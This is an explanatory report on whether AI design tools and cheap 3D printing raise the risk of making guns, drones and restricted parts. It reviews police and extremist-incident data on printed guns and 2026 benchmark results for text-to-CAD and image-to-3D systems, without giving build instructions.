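# AI assistance and desktop fabrication as a route to weapons and restricted parts

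## What is AI-assisted fabrication?

AI-assisted fabrication is the making of physical objects with computer-controlled machines, where artificial intelligence (AI) does some of the design, preparation or supervision. The two main kinds of machine are 3D printers, which build an object layer by layer from a digital model (additive manufacturing), and computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut an object from solid material. Factories have used both for decades, and households can now buy small versions. A person who has never drawn a part can now describe one to an AI system in a sentence.

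Most of what people make this way is ordinary. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) mentions toys, prosthetic limbs and aeroplane parts alongside firearms. But the same tools can make gun parts, drone parts and components whose export a government restricts. Whether AI makes those easier to produce depends on which part of the work is hard without it.

### From idea to working part

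Someone replacing a cracked shelf bracket that shops no longer sell starts by working out where the holes must go, how much weight the bracket will carry, and how much room there is under the shelf. This step doesn't require software. A mistake here carries through every later stage, because the machine follows the design accurately even when the design is wrong.

Next, the owner draws the bracket in computer-aided design (CAD) software, a tool for defining a part's shape and dimensions. Beginners often get stuck at this step. *Text-to-CadQuery* (Xie and Ju, 2025) describes CAD modelling as a complex task that typically requires technical expertise and familiarity with specialised tools.

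A printer cannot run a CAD file directly. *QuietPrint* (Ghazi Asgar and Reddy, 2026), a paper on the security of 3D printers, describes how the file is converted. Each CAD program has its own file format, so the designer exports the shape to a common one, a mesh of triangles that covers the object's surface. A program called a slicer then divides the mesh into layers and writes G-code, a long list of simple commands that control where the nozzle moves and how fast the fan runs. CNC machines also run on G-code, but a different kind of program works out the cutter's path. Each conversion loses information. The CAD file records holes and walls that a designer can edit, the mesh records only a surface, and the G-code consists mostly of movements and need not identify the object being made.

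Then the printer runs, often for hours, and the job may fail partway. If it succeeds, the owner cleans up the bracket (finishing), screws it to the wall (assembly) and loads the shelf a little at a time to see whether it holds (testing). These last stages attract less attention than the printing, but they matter because a bracket can look perfect and still snap. A bracket is also an easy case because it is a single piece with no moving parts. The components of a more complicated device have to fit and work together, and the maker will usually have to buy some of them, such as motors and electronics.

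### Machines, services and prices

Consumer 3D printers are cheap. Most of the machines in Tom's Hardware's *Best 3D Printers for Beginners 2026* (2026) cost between about $200 and $400, and several level themselves, a job once done by hand. The guide's first choice, the i7 from the Chinese company Creality, cost $339 on pre-order. In China the i7 sells for 1,899 yuan, less than most smartphones, according to *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

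The same report puts China's exports of 3D printers at 3.62 million in the first half of 2026. That makes a June estimate of the number of printers in the whole world look badly out of date. ABC News quoted Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, who put the total at over 3 million.

Growth is concentrated in the cheapest printers. *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026), from the market research firm CONTEXT, reports that shipments of printers under $2,500 rose 39% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Shipments of machines between $2,500 and $20,000 fell 22%, mostly because buyers switched to the cheaper ones. Industrial systems cost over $100,000. But a printer's price is no longer a good guide to its use, because businesses now run large numbers of consumer printers in "print farms". The largest that 财联社 found in China has about 15,000 printers.

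Estimates of the 3D printing industry's size differ. Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2026 Values Additive Manufacturing Market at $24.2B* (2026) reports that revenue grew 10.9% in 2025 to $24.2 billion. A rival firm's *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again* gives a total a third lower for the same year. Printing services brought in 48% of the revenue that Wohlers Associates counted, compared with 26% for selling and servicing machines, so a good deal of printing is done on equipment the customer doesn't own.

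Desktop CNC machines have fallen in price faster than they have become easier to use. Makera (2026) advertised one in June at an introductory $1,099. *Makera Carvera Air Makes Milling a Breeze* (2026), Make:'s review of another Makera machine, praises its simplified software but places desktop milling roughly where 3D printing was 12 years earlier, when users had to know the right speeds themselves. The machine cuts aluminium slowly, and the reviewer would not let it run overnight.

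Someone without a machine can use an on-demand manufacturing service, a company that makes parts from files its customers upload. One such company, Xometry, estimates price and delivery in real time (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Its software also recommends one of 20 manufacturing processes for each part. Buyers accept the recommendation more than 85% of the time, according to the trade publication 3D ADEPT, and the improvement over the previous software was largest among first-time customers. Customers can therefore use industrial equipment without learning to run it, and the company can look at what it is making.

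Cloud labs apply the same idea to experiments. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) describes them as fully automated laboratories that customers use remotely, increasingly with AI-enabled research and analysis. The provider houses the equipment, which handles chemicals and biological samples rather than making parts, and takes over much of the manual work. So far, only a handful of companies sell access, according to the 2026 essay *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, and contracts at one of them reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Staff also work with each customer to adapt experiments to the equipment, so new users have to establish a relationship with the company before ordering anything.

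### What the AI does

The kinds of AI help differ mainly in how much work they leave to the user. A chat assistant leaves nearly all of it. The bracket's owner can ask what a slicer does, or send a photograph of a failed print and ask what went wrong, but still has to fix the problem.

Text-to-CAD turns a written description into an editable design file. In Xie and Ju's method, a language model writes a short program that builds the shape in steps, such as drawing an outline, giving it thickness and cutting a hole. Running the program produces the design file. Most earlier systems generated specialised drawing commands that general-purpose language models could not handle, so researchers had to train new models from scratch. Using ordinary programming code avoids this because the models have already learned to write it. Code also makes some mistakes easy to fix. While preparing their training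 data, Xie and Ju ran each program and returned any error message to the model for another attempt.

Image-to-3D produces a three-dimensional shape from one or more pictures. Consumers can already buy products that do this. *创想三维2026年上半年营收16.26亿元，同比增长12.9%* (杨, 2026) reports that Creality's i7 series can model and print an object from a photograph. This works better for a figurine than for a bracket, because a single photograph doesn't show an object's back or exact size, and a bracket may not fit if its holes are slightly off.

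With other software, the user specifies the forces and supports, and the program searches for a shape that will bear the load with little material. Engineers had such programs long before language models. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The language model proposes a structure, a conventional simulation calculates how it behaves under load, and the designs are ranked from best to worst.

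That tool is one of 33 in a library that the group, based at Carnegie Mellon University, built for agents, meaning AI systems that operate software themselves. In one example, the user asks in a sentence for a bracket that will print without supports. The agent writes the CAD program, measures the resulting shape, checks it from three views, then reorients it, alters details that would print badly, and returns validated design files. In a second example, the user asks whether a bracket will bend too far under a given load, and the agent runs a simulation and compares the result with a hand calculation before answering. Another tool inspects a print layer by layer through a camera and proposes corrections, which it applies if the user approves. *TOOLCAD* (2026) describes a similar agent that plans a part and then builds it by calling modelling tools in sequence. An agent with a web browser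 could also upload the file to a manufacturing service and order the part.

The bracket examples illustrate intended use, and Chandrasekhar and colleagues have not yet run a controlled comparison of agents with and without their library. Even if the examples are taken at face value, an assistant helps most with design and machine instructions, which consist of text and numbers. It helps less with finishing and assembly, where it can give advice but the owner still has to do the work.

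### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is researchers' term for how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task. Measuring it for AI requires a counterfactual baseline, which is what the same person could achieve with existing files, guides and search engines but no AI. Suppose 40 out of 100 beginners could replace the bracket using a search engine, and 55 could do it if they also had AI. The uplift is 15 percentage points rather than 55, because 40 of the beginners could have done it without AI.

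People can already find designs for many printed objects without AI, and the supply is growing. MakerWorld, a site where users share designs, has nearly 3 million models and gains almost 100,000 a month, 财联社 reports. If someone needs a bracket and the right one is already there, text-to-CAD adds nothing. It helps when the bracket is unusual, or when the available file almost fits and the person does not know how to change it.

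Turning the file into a working bracket takes, among other things, tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. An experienced user can see early on that a print is going wrong, or feel that a screw is about to strip. Printer makers have been reducing the need for such skill for years, for example with self-levelling machines. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe a similar effect from their AI tools, whose instructions encode what an expert user knows, such as which inputs matter, which defaults are safe and how to read the output. Knowledge that an expert can write down may not be tacit in the strict sense, but the lack of it still kept beginners out. It is harder to say how much skill remains that nobody can write down, and the amount probably varies a good deal from one object to another. In biology, *No there are not hundreds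 of cloud labs in biology* cautions that people who try to automate a laboratory bench with code run into hardware trouble, and may wish they had learned to pipette instead.

The same tool can therefore help some people much more than others. Novices lack CAD skill and workshop habits, so they have the most to gain at the design stage but are also the least likely to notice a wrong answer. In a user test in *PR-CAD* (2026), novices who refined a design step by step with an AI tool outperformed experts who had AI generate the design in one go. The result is limited because both groups had AI and nobody had to make or use the objects they modelled.

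A skilled hobbyist owns the machine, has already made the usual mistakes and can design a bracket without help. AI saves this person time and helps with related subjects in which they are still a novice, such as stress calculation. A good design file may also be more useful to them than to a beginner, because they can carry out the manual stages.

A state programme employs engineers and machinists and has its own test equipment, so AI can hardly raise its chance of making a bracket. AI might help it work faster or try more designs. The programme is more likely to be held back by a lack of materials and machines that other governments will not sell to it. Military suppliers are already buying industrial printers. CONTEXT notes that the manufacturer EOS recently announced its biggest contract ever, with a maker of defence drones.

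What matters for weapons and restricted parts is whether AI and cheap fabrication together enable more than each does separately. There is a simple reason to expect that they might. Making an object is a chain of stages, and a person has to get through all of them. If the stages are independent, the chances multiply:

P(success) = P(design) × P(fabrication) × P(finishing, assembly and testing)

With invented probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the overall chance of success is 4.5%. A design tool that raises the first probability to 0.9 increases the overall chance to 13.5%, as does an easier printer that raises the second to 0.9. With both, the overall chance is 40.5%. Each improvement alone adds 9 percentage points, while the two together add 36, twice the sum of the separate gains.

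If the last value is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same two improvements raise the overall chance of success from about 0.5% to about 4%, and most failures then occur in work that neither tool helps with. Real stages are not independent, and a maker whose bracket breaks can try again. Still, how much the combination helps someone make a gun, a drone or a restricted part will depend heavily on how hard the remaining manual work is and who is doing it.

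## What does the record of 3D-printed guns and drones show?

People have been printing guns since 2013, and police in several countries now count the ones they find. For most of that time no AI system could have helped the makers much, so the record shows how far people get with shared files, cheap printers and advice from one another. The record for printed drones is shorter and consists mostly of individual cases.

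### From the Liberator to semi-automatic guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group led by Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed parts. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. According to *Printing Violence* (2025), a white paper from the American gun control group Everytown, Wilson saw the pistol as part of a larger political project to stop governments enforcing laws at all. Defense Distributed later fought the US State Department over the right to publish such files, and has since built its own AI system.

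Within a week, two reporters from the Mail on Sunday had printed a Liberator and carried the parts onto a Eurostar train in London. An Israeli television crew took an assembled one into parliament the same year. Politicians and journalists talked of hijackings and assassinations, but The Register, a British technology site, argued in a headline that the Liberator proved a 3D printer could not make a working gun.

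For some years the sceptics looked right. The Liberator fired one shot at a time and broke after a few. Even Everytown, which campaigns against printed guns, calls the Liberator more of a theoretical threat than a practical one.

By the early 2020s hobbyists had moved from single-shot pistols to semi-automatic guns, which reload themselves after each shot. Guns that are printed almost whole are still less reliable and less durable than factory ones. The most reliable kind combines a printed frame with factory-made parts, and Everytown says this is also the most common kind in the United States. So a "3D-printed gun" can be mostly factory-made, because its maker bought the parts that are hardest to manufacture.

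### Why use grew

3D printers became cheaper and easier to run. The Mail on Sunday's reporters paid £1,700 for theirs in 2013, several times the price of a beginner's machine today. ABC News reported an industry estimate of roughly hundredfold growth in the number of printers worldwide between 2012 and 2026. Most New York City schools now have them, according to CBS News. But a cheap printer was not much use for making guns while those printed from the available designs broke after a few shots.

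Online communities worked on that problem. Designers released early versions, volunteers tested them and reported what failed, and the designers fixed the problems. Members also answered beginners' questions. Most members are hobbyists and gun-rights advocates who act within American law, and many of the best-known designers have denounced extremists' use of their work. Everytown describes these communities less favorably, citing designers who celebrate online when police recover a gun they designed at a crime scene. The members' advice also reaches people in countries where making a gun is a crime.

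The instructions improved along with the designs. One semi-automatic gun, which came with a step-by-step guide written for readers outside the United States, became the most popular printed gun among both extremists and young offenders. Such a guide teaches much of what earlier makers had to learn through failure.

In a 2023 study summarised by Everytown, Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues found more than 1,000 different gun design files in about 2,100 places online. Publication sped up in 2019, surged in 2021 and 2022, and shifted towards more reliable types. Download counts are a worse guide to what people were making. One popular site claims about 15,000 downloads for a semi-automatic pistol, far fewer than the Liberator had in two days, even though the later gun is much more usable.

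Legally sold components also helped. US federal law generally treats one component, the frame or receiver, as the firearm, so someone who makes that part at home can buy the rest without a background check.

The last cause is the decline of a rival product, the gun kit. A privately made firearm, or ghost gun, is made outside a licensed factory, usually without the serial number that lets police trace it. Most of the ghost guns that police first encountered came from kits of nearly finished parts. In 2022 the US government began regulating the kits as firearms, and the leading kit maker, Polymer80, went out of business in 2024 after lawsuits and state bans. Everytown (2025) reports that police recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell 43% between 2022 and 2024, and argues that people who would once have bought a kit now print instead.

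New York's numbers fit that argument. According to the City of New York (2025), police recovered 394 privately made firearms in 2023 and 438 in 2024, a rise of 44. Over the same period, recoveries of printed guns in the city rose by 90, from 33 to 123, according to Everytown data in Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). If the larger total includes the printed guns, recoveries of other privately made firearms fell by 46. This doesn't prove that the same people switched from kits to printers, and the two sets of figures may not be exactly comparable.

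### What the counts include

The US national figures come from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which traces guns for police forces. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts 1,629 privately made firearms that police recovered and reported in 2017, and 27,490 in 2023. The table lists the national count alongside New York City's and Everytown's count of printed guns in 20 cities.

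| Year | Privately made firearms reported to ATF | Conversion devices within that total | Privately made firearms, New York City | Printed guns, 20 US cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 2,648 | – | 17 | – |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 48 | – |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 150 | 32 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 263 | – |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 585 | – |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 394 | – |
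| 2024 | – | – | 438 | 325 |

The national figures often quoted in news stories about printed guns cover every kind of privately made firearm and do not show how many were printed. ATF did not upgrade its tracing system to record printed guns until August 2024.

The total also includes conversion devices, small attachments that turn a semi-automatic gun into an automatic one. American law classes them as machine guns even though they cannot fire on their own. Without them, the count fell by 11%, from about 24,300 in 2022 to about 21,700 in 2023, while the total rose slightly. The subtraction is rough because ATF's breakdown by type lists fewer machine-gun items for those two years than its separate count of conversion devices. Still, the growth in privately made guns themselves seems to have stopped by 2023, around the time kits became harder to buy.

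ATF attributes the rise partly to police learning to recognise these guns, and believes that forces hold many more that they never submitted. Only about 55% of American law enforcement agencies used its tracing system in 2024, according to the Justice Department. The recorded totals are therefore too low, even though better reporting exaggerates their growth.

Not every traced gun has been used in a crime. Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, points out that police trace many guns because they found them or are investigating someone for possession. He estimates that nearly 10% of traced guns are linked to a violent crime. For privately made firearms, ATF's figures for 2017 to 2023 show about 1,700 homicide-related cases and 4,100 other violent crimes, together 6% of the total. The periods and categories differ, but these figures give no evidence that a privately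 made gun is more likely than an ordinary one to turn up in a violent crime. ATF published newer trace data in 2026, so its overall trace figures now extend beyond 2023.

Counts of printed guns alone are much smaller. The 20 cities in Everytown's data recovered 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Jamaica Gleaner's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), an Associated Press story, gives almost the same totals but attributes them to about two dozen police departments. The cities that track printed guns may well be the ones where police noticed a problem. Officers also find more printed guns once they know what to look for, which could explain part of the tenfold rise but probably not all of it.

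*NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that New York police seized 199 privately made firearms by 10 August 2026, compared with 168 by that date in 2025 and 304 in 2024. A police spokesperson said that printed guns were still increasing within that smaller total. Published counts for the same police force can differ widely, however. Kriegstein cites police data giving 10 recoveries for 2020, while the city government gives 150.

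Outside the United States, Ontario's tracing programme received five privately made firearms in 2020 and 213 in 2023. The academic study that Everytown cites on police encounters found 186 cases worldwide between mid-2014 and August 2023, with 13 times as many in 2020–2022 as in the three years before. In December 2026 a German police union said that officers were finding printed guns across the country, according to *Polizeigewerkschaft warnt vor 3D-gedruckten Waffen* (2026).

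New Zealand has some of the most recent numbers, which are easy to misread because they mostly count parts rather than whole guns. Police there seized 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed parts in one week of October 2026, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). A search near Christchurch that same week led to headlines about hundreds of printed guns, parts and ammunition. The police statement in LiveNews.co.nz's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) lists more than 350 printed parts but only five working printed guns. Police say the unfinished guns could have become working ones, which is reasonable, since one of the five printers was running when they arrived. The two parts totals may overlap, so adding them could count the same parts twice.

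### Right-wing extremists

Ordinary criminals account for most cases, but researchers have studied extremists more, partly because of the fears of 2013. In 2024, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism and technology at the Royal Military College of Canada, published a dataset of 35 incidents involving right-wing extremists between January 2017 and June 2024.

He found cases by reading newspapers in six languages every day, then added court and police records. He included a case if someone clearly intended to use 3D printing for guns or gun accessories and had a right-wing motive. Owning the files was enough to qualify. In 12 of the 35 cases the person had files but had made nothing, and in 22 or 23 (he gives both figures) the person tried to make or obtain a gun.

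Some likely cases fell outside these rules. Veilleux-Lepage left out three cases because each person's ideology was unclear. He also left out Steven Carrillo, a US Air Force sergeant whose attacks in California killed two people in 2020. Carrillo had bought from a man who sold more than 600 printed conversion devices, but no record shows whether he used one. Recent cases are also undercounted because motives can take years to become public. Australian police arrested a man in September 2021 over a printed gun and an alleged plot against an electrical substation, but prosecutors did not describe his aims as white nationalist until his trial in May 2024.

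The timing is similar to that in the police counts. Veilleux-Lepage found at most one incident a year up to 2019, then four in 2020, eight each in 2021 and 2022, and 11 in 2023. Britain had the most, with nine. Strict gun laws may push British extremists towards printing, but prosecutors there can also charge people under terrorism law for having the gun files, which creates cases that would not exist elsewhere. In one of the nine British cases, a court convicted Daniel Harris of terrorism offences although he had failed to make anything resembling a gun.

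Police or press reports tied 19 of the 35 incidents to a plan for violence. In 13 of those, printed guns were the only firearms in the plan. Veilleux-Lepage doesn't total the plots that police stopped, but nearly all the cases he describes ended in an arrest before any attack. The main exception is the October 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, where the gunman failed to get into a synagogue and then killed two people nearby. Several of his homemade guns had printed parts. He also owned a factory-made gun, and wrote that he wanted to show that improvised weapons worked.

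His reasoning was unusual, but at least six of the people who tried to make or obtain a printed gun already had conventional ones. Veilleux-Lepage identified a wish for an alternative to conventional guns in 17 cases and a financial motive in five. For some of the others, the printed gun was partly a symbol. Assuming that everyone in these cases would otherwise have had no gun would overstate what printing contributed.

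By mid-2024 nobody had hijacked a plane or train with a printed gun or used one in a high-profile political assassination. Those predictions were based on a sound worry that printed guns could get past metal detectors. ATF describes a 2021 search of a Wisconsin basement that found a working printed pistol, which a certified metal detector failed to detect. Its maker was a convicted felon who traded guns for methamphetamine. The first warnings, in 2013, were about terrorists on aeroplanes, but the technology went mostly to people who wanted guns for more ordinary reasons. In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York, and police say he probably used a 3D-printed gun.

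### Young offenders and jihadists

Teenagers appear often in the later cases. *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (Dass, 2025) counts at least 80 cases since 2018 involving people aged 24 or under, in a database of 325 worldwide. More than half were in the United States. Nineteen had links to terrorism, 17 of them to the far right, and most of the rest were ordinary crime. Everytown describes a 14-year-old in Detroit who ran a printing operation from his home. It also describes a case in Utica, New York, where police found a 16-year-old running another operation after a younger boy allegedly fired a printed gun and hit a house and a car.

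About two-thirds of Dass's cases involved making and possessing guns, but someone fired a gun in only eight cases, and most of those shootings were accidental or unplanned. Police usually intervened before anyone fired a gun. Dass's data come mainly from the press, so some of the growth in cases since 2021 may reflect journalists' increased interest. He also expects that he has missed some cases.

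Conversion devices have probably done more harm among this group than whole printed guns. Dass lists several shootings by 14- and 15-year-olds using factory-made guns fitted with these devices, including the killing of a New Jersey police officer in March 2025. He does not say how many of the devices were printed. Counts of printed guns would exclude these shootings even if the devices were printed, because the guns were factory-made.

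One of Dass's cases shows that printing a gun remained difficult even for someone highly motivated. A 17-year-old in Singapore was planning attacks on mosques when an American gun maker suggested that he print a gun and ammunition. He decided against it because of cost and technical problems, despite the gun maker's advice and years of published designs.

Jihadists took up 3D printing later than the far right did. *3D-Printed Warfare* (Elkind, 2026) describes growing jihadist interest since 2024 and cites a poster from an ISIS-affiliated outlet that urged supporters to make the same semi-automatic gun the far right favours. In September 2025 US prosecutors charged Andrew Hastings, a former National Guard member, with trying to supply al-Qaeda with printed gun parts and more than 100 conversion devices; his contact was an undercover agent.

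Elkind judges that printing is still a supplementary or experimental capability for these groups. Their propaganda continues to recommend knives, vehicles and arson, which need no workshop and attract little suspicion beforehand. A technology can become much easier to use without violent people adopting it, because they compare it with the methods they already have.

### Printed drones

Nobody traces drones the way ATF traces guns, so the evidence consists of separate cases, few of them well documented. In the clearest case, Mohammad Al-Bared, a student in Birmingham, England, used a 3D printer to make a drone intended to carry an explosive or chemical weapon for ISIS. He planned to join the group in West Africa, but a court jailed him before he could. He got further than many people in the gun cases because he had made the drone, but he had not used it in an attack.

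The Antwerp case of October 2025 is weaker evidence. Belgian police arrested three young men on suspicion of planning to attack politicians with explosives carried by drones, and found a 3D printer at the home of one of them. The authorities concluded that the suspects probably meant to print some drone components, but this is an inference, and many young men own 3D printers.

The FBI arrested Skyler Philippi in Tennessee in November 2024 over an alleged plot to fly a homemade drone carrying explosives into an electrical substation. Dass includes him among young people who tried to print weapons other than guns, but does not say which parts, if any, came from a printer. The arrest is therefore good evidence of interest in drones but provides little evidence about printing.

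Armed groups that hold territory are in a different position. According to a July 2024 United Nations report cited by Elkind, al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, was experimenting with printing to make weapons and adapt commercial drones. In Myanmar, fighters resisting the military government have used printed guns in ambushes. Elkind thinks printing appeals to drone makers partly because it has been shown to work in war zones.

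We can't infer much from this wartime production about what one person can do at home. An armed group can divide the work among several people and test openly. It can also accept a drone that fails half the time, because it will launch more. A lone plotter has to do every job himself, and each test risks drawing attention. Organised groups have also made weapons without printers. The Polish resistance built submachine guns in a secret Warsaw workshop during the Second World War, and Argentine insurgents later made about 5,000 copies of a Swedish model. A printer may save such a group time or parts without giving it a new ability.

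None of these accounts describes an offender using AI to design or make a weapon. Elkind and Dass describe people using manuals, shared files, chat groups and human contacts. The lack of any mention of AI is more convincing for the older cases, because ChatGPT, the first widely used chat assistant, appeared only at the end of 2022, and 22 of Veilleux-Lepage's 35 incidents date from that year or earlier. It is weaker evidence for the later cases, since police and reporters may not have asked about AI.

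### What the timing implies for forecasts

The Liberator showed in 2013 that a printed gun could fire. Recorded use stayed low until about 2020, when police counts and extremist incidents both began to climb quickly. The basic idea was the same, but designs had become more reliable, good instructions were available, printers had become cheap, and beginners had a place to ask questions. In 2013, both the people who were alarmed and the sceptics made the mistake of judging the technology by its first example. The first group assumed that a demonstration would soon lead to use, while the sceptics assumed that later guns would also be bad.

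In 2019, the designs and guides for printed guns, which were already multiplying, were a better warning than the incidents, which were so few that a forecaster might have called the guns a novelty. The same could happen with AI-assisted fabrication, so a few years without cases would not be strong evidence that none are coming. Cases could also come sooner than they did with printed guns if AI takes over some of the explaining and troubleshooting that volunteers spent years on. However, part of the growth after 2020 had nothing to do with printing. Kit guns were spreading at the same time, and their later decline pushed some buyers towards printers.

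Fast early growth doesn't last forever either. Everytown's Nick Suplina told the Associated Press that printed guns are following the early path of kit guns, with recoveries doubling or tripling every year. The comparison is a good one, but growth in kit guns later slowed. National counts of privately made firearms rose twelvefold between 2017 and 2021 and were almost flat by 2023.

Growth in the number of printed guns recovered in New York may already have slowed. Recoveries nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, and another year at that pace would have meant about 460 in 2025. Kriegstein reports that police recovered only 293 privately made firearms of every kind that year, so growth slowed unless the figures are badly inconsistent.

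Gun-rights advocates reply that the numbers are tiny. Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, calculates that privately made firearms were 3.2% of the guns traced from 2017 to 2023, and 5.4% in 2023. ATF counted 515,121 traces that year, so his second figure is about right. Printed guns are only part of that 5.4%. New York police seized about 6,500 guns a year between 2022 and mid-2025, and the 123 printed guns of 2024 come to roughly 2% of that. The advocates are right about gun crime in the United States as a whole, since the national figures would hardly change if every printed gun disappeared.

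Printed guns' share of all crime guns is a poor measure of uplift, however, because it depends on how easily people can get other guns. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, another gun control group, told NPR that printed guns are increasing fastest where gun laws are strictest. An American adult with a clean record can buy a better gun in a shop than he could print, but a 14-year-old, a convicted felon and most people in Britain cannot. Printed guns could become common among those groups and still be a small percentage of the guns that American police recover.

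## What can AI design tools produce?

Printed guns became usable because volunteers made test copies, reported what broke and fixed the files. AI can now produce a new design from a sentence or a photograph in minutes, but no one has tested the design. Its usefulness depends on how much the tool got right and how much the sentence or photograph left unspecified.

### How text-to-CAD works

A text-to-CAD model writes a program that builds the part in steps, and each step changes the solid that the next one works on. To round an edge, the program has to specify which edge, but the edge doesn't exist until the earlier steps have run. *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the language model describe the edge in words and a second model find it on the half-built solid.

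First drafts often fail, so many systems check and revise them. *CADSmith* (2026) does this with two loops. If the program crashes, an AI agent reads the error message and corrects the code, up to three times. If the program runs but builds the wrong shape, another agent describes the geometric errors and the code is revised, up to five times. The computer reports crashes, but detecting a wrong shape requires something to measure it against, and a request such as "a bracket for my shelf" contains hardly any measurements.

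A program is easier to edit than a bare surface, so a user can thicken a wall by changing one number. *StepCAD* (Nehme and Ahmed, 2026) reconstructs such a program from a finished surface. A model proposes construction steps while comparing the target with what it has built so far, and a search then tries small changes and keeps those that improve the match. The method is intended for scans and AI-generated shapes. Nehme and Ahmed aim only to reproduce the shape and do not claim to recover the original designer's intent, so a hole in the wrong place on the surface will also be in the wrong place in the program.

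### How image-to-3D works

A photograph shows one side of an object, so an image-to-3D model predicts the rest based on what similar objects usually look like in large collections of 3D shapes. *InstructMesh* (Faruqi, Hradilak and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current systems work in two stages. The first produces a rough version of the whole object, and the second turns it into a detailed surface. In Trellis, a widely used model of this kind, the rough version is a grid of small cubes, 64 along each side, so any finer detail has to come from the second stage.

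Developers mostly train these models to produce shapes that look right in pictures, which helps explain their typical mistakes. For example, a model can produce a mug that looks right but is unusable because its top is sealed.

To find out how common such mistakes are, Faruqi and colleagues took 120 of the most popular printable models on the file-sharing site Thingiverse and used Trellis to rebuild each model from a single picture. Two experts compared the copies with the originals and found more than one kind of flaw in 94 of the 120 (78.3%). Nearly half lacked an opening that the object needed, and about a fifth had walls that were uneven or too thin. In 13.5%, a hinge or other joint had become solid.

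Some of these flaws are easy to repair. With the InstructMesh tool, a user highlights the faulty area and requests a change by describing it or moving a slider. The 12 novices who tried it could find and fix flaws that were visible on the screen. The tool is not meant to repair fused joints, because current image-to-3D methods don't support working mechanisms.

### Results on ordinary parts

Researchers have published several tests of text-to-CAD in 2026, one of which includes a model from this autumn. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on specifications for 106 objects, such as chairs, tables and business card holders, most of which have several parts. Each model had one attempt to write a program for each object. To pass, the program had to run and produce geometrically valid solids that did not overlap. The design also needed the right components, correctly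 connected, and an AI judge had to conclude from drawings that it would serve its purpose.

| Model | Program runs | Valid geometry | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.8% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 31.1% | 27.4% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 56.6% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 58.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | 66.0% | 34.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 89.6% | 57.5% |

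GPT-6 Astra wrote a working program almost every time, but more than 40% of its designs failed at least one check. The improvement over earlier models matters more than that failure rate. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, passed every check on two of the 106 objects, while Astra did so on 61. The set-up may explain part of the gap, because only Astra ran through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The best open-weight model in the test, meaning one that anyone can download and run without its developer's control, was well behind.

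These specifications also gave the models the components, their connections, and the spacing between them. A beginner usually could not write such a specification, and someone who could would already have done much of the design work.

Results are worse when the AI has less information. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on real parts from factory machinery, presented as text, engineering drawings, photographs or computer-made images. On 1,745 single-part tasks, GPT-5.5 produced a valid CAD model about 93% of the time. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct part, these valid models averaged 0.38 for volume overlap and 0.14 for surface overlap. A slight offset is enough to ruin the surface score, and an AI judge gave the same outputs 74 out of 100 for resembling the requested part. The typical output was therefore recognisable but inaccurate. Common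 faults included missing fine details and, in objects with several parts, misplaced components. *BenchCAD* (2026), a test built on 17,900 parts, also finds that current AI models struggle with fine detail.

Revision helps beginners. In the *PR-CAD* user test, novices succeeded 31.25% of the time with a single request and 81.25% when they could keep asking for changes. Experts went from 56.25% to 100%. Novices needed about four and a half rounds at roughly five minutes each, or about 24 minutes for a typical design. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but all four percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a small test.

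AI is also much better at changing an existing design than at creating one. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models on creating 300 parts from descriptions and on editing the same 300 parts. The models succeeded at 59% to 72% of the edits, but only 5% to 30% of the parts they created met the requirements. These were older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had one attempt at each task, so today's rates are probably higher. If the gap between the two tasks persists, AI will help most where a good file already exists and someone wants to adapt it. Shared files would then matter more, because AI would let people modify them who could not have done so themselves.

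### Fit, strength and moving parts

A shape can look right and still fail to meet engineering requirements. In the same test by Singh and colleagues, 1,030 of the 2,400 generated programs produced a valid solid, but 58.1% of those solids failed at least one requirement, such as a dimension, the number of holes or a minimum wall thickness. Only 18% of all the programs produced a solid that met every requirement.

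To check strength, the researchers simulated the generated part and a reference part under the same load. The best model's parts behaved like the reference in 46.3% of the comparisons that could run. One program had a fault that was not visible in the default version of its part. Changing the radius of a flange also changed two other features that should have stayed the same. The part worked in the simulation at every size, but at the smallest size the stress was three times that in the reference design.

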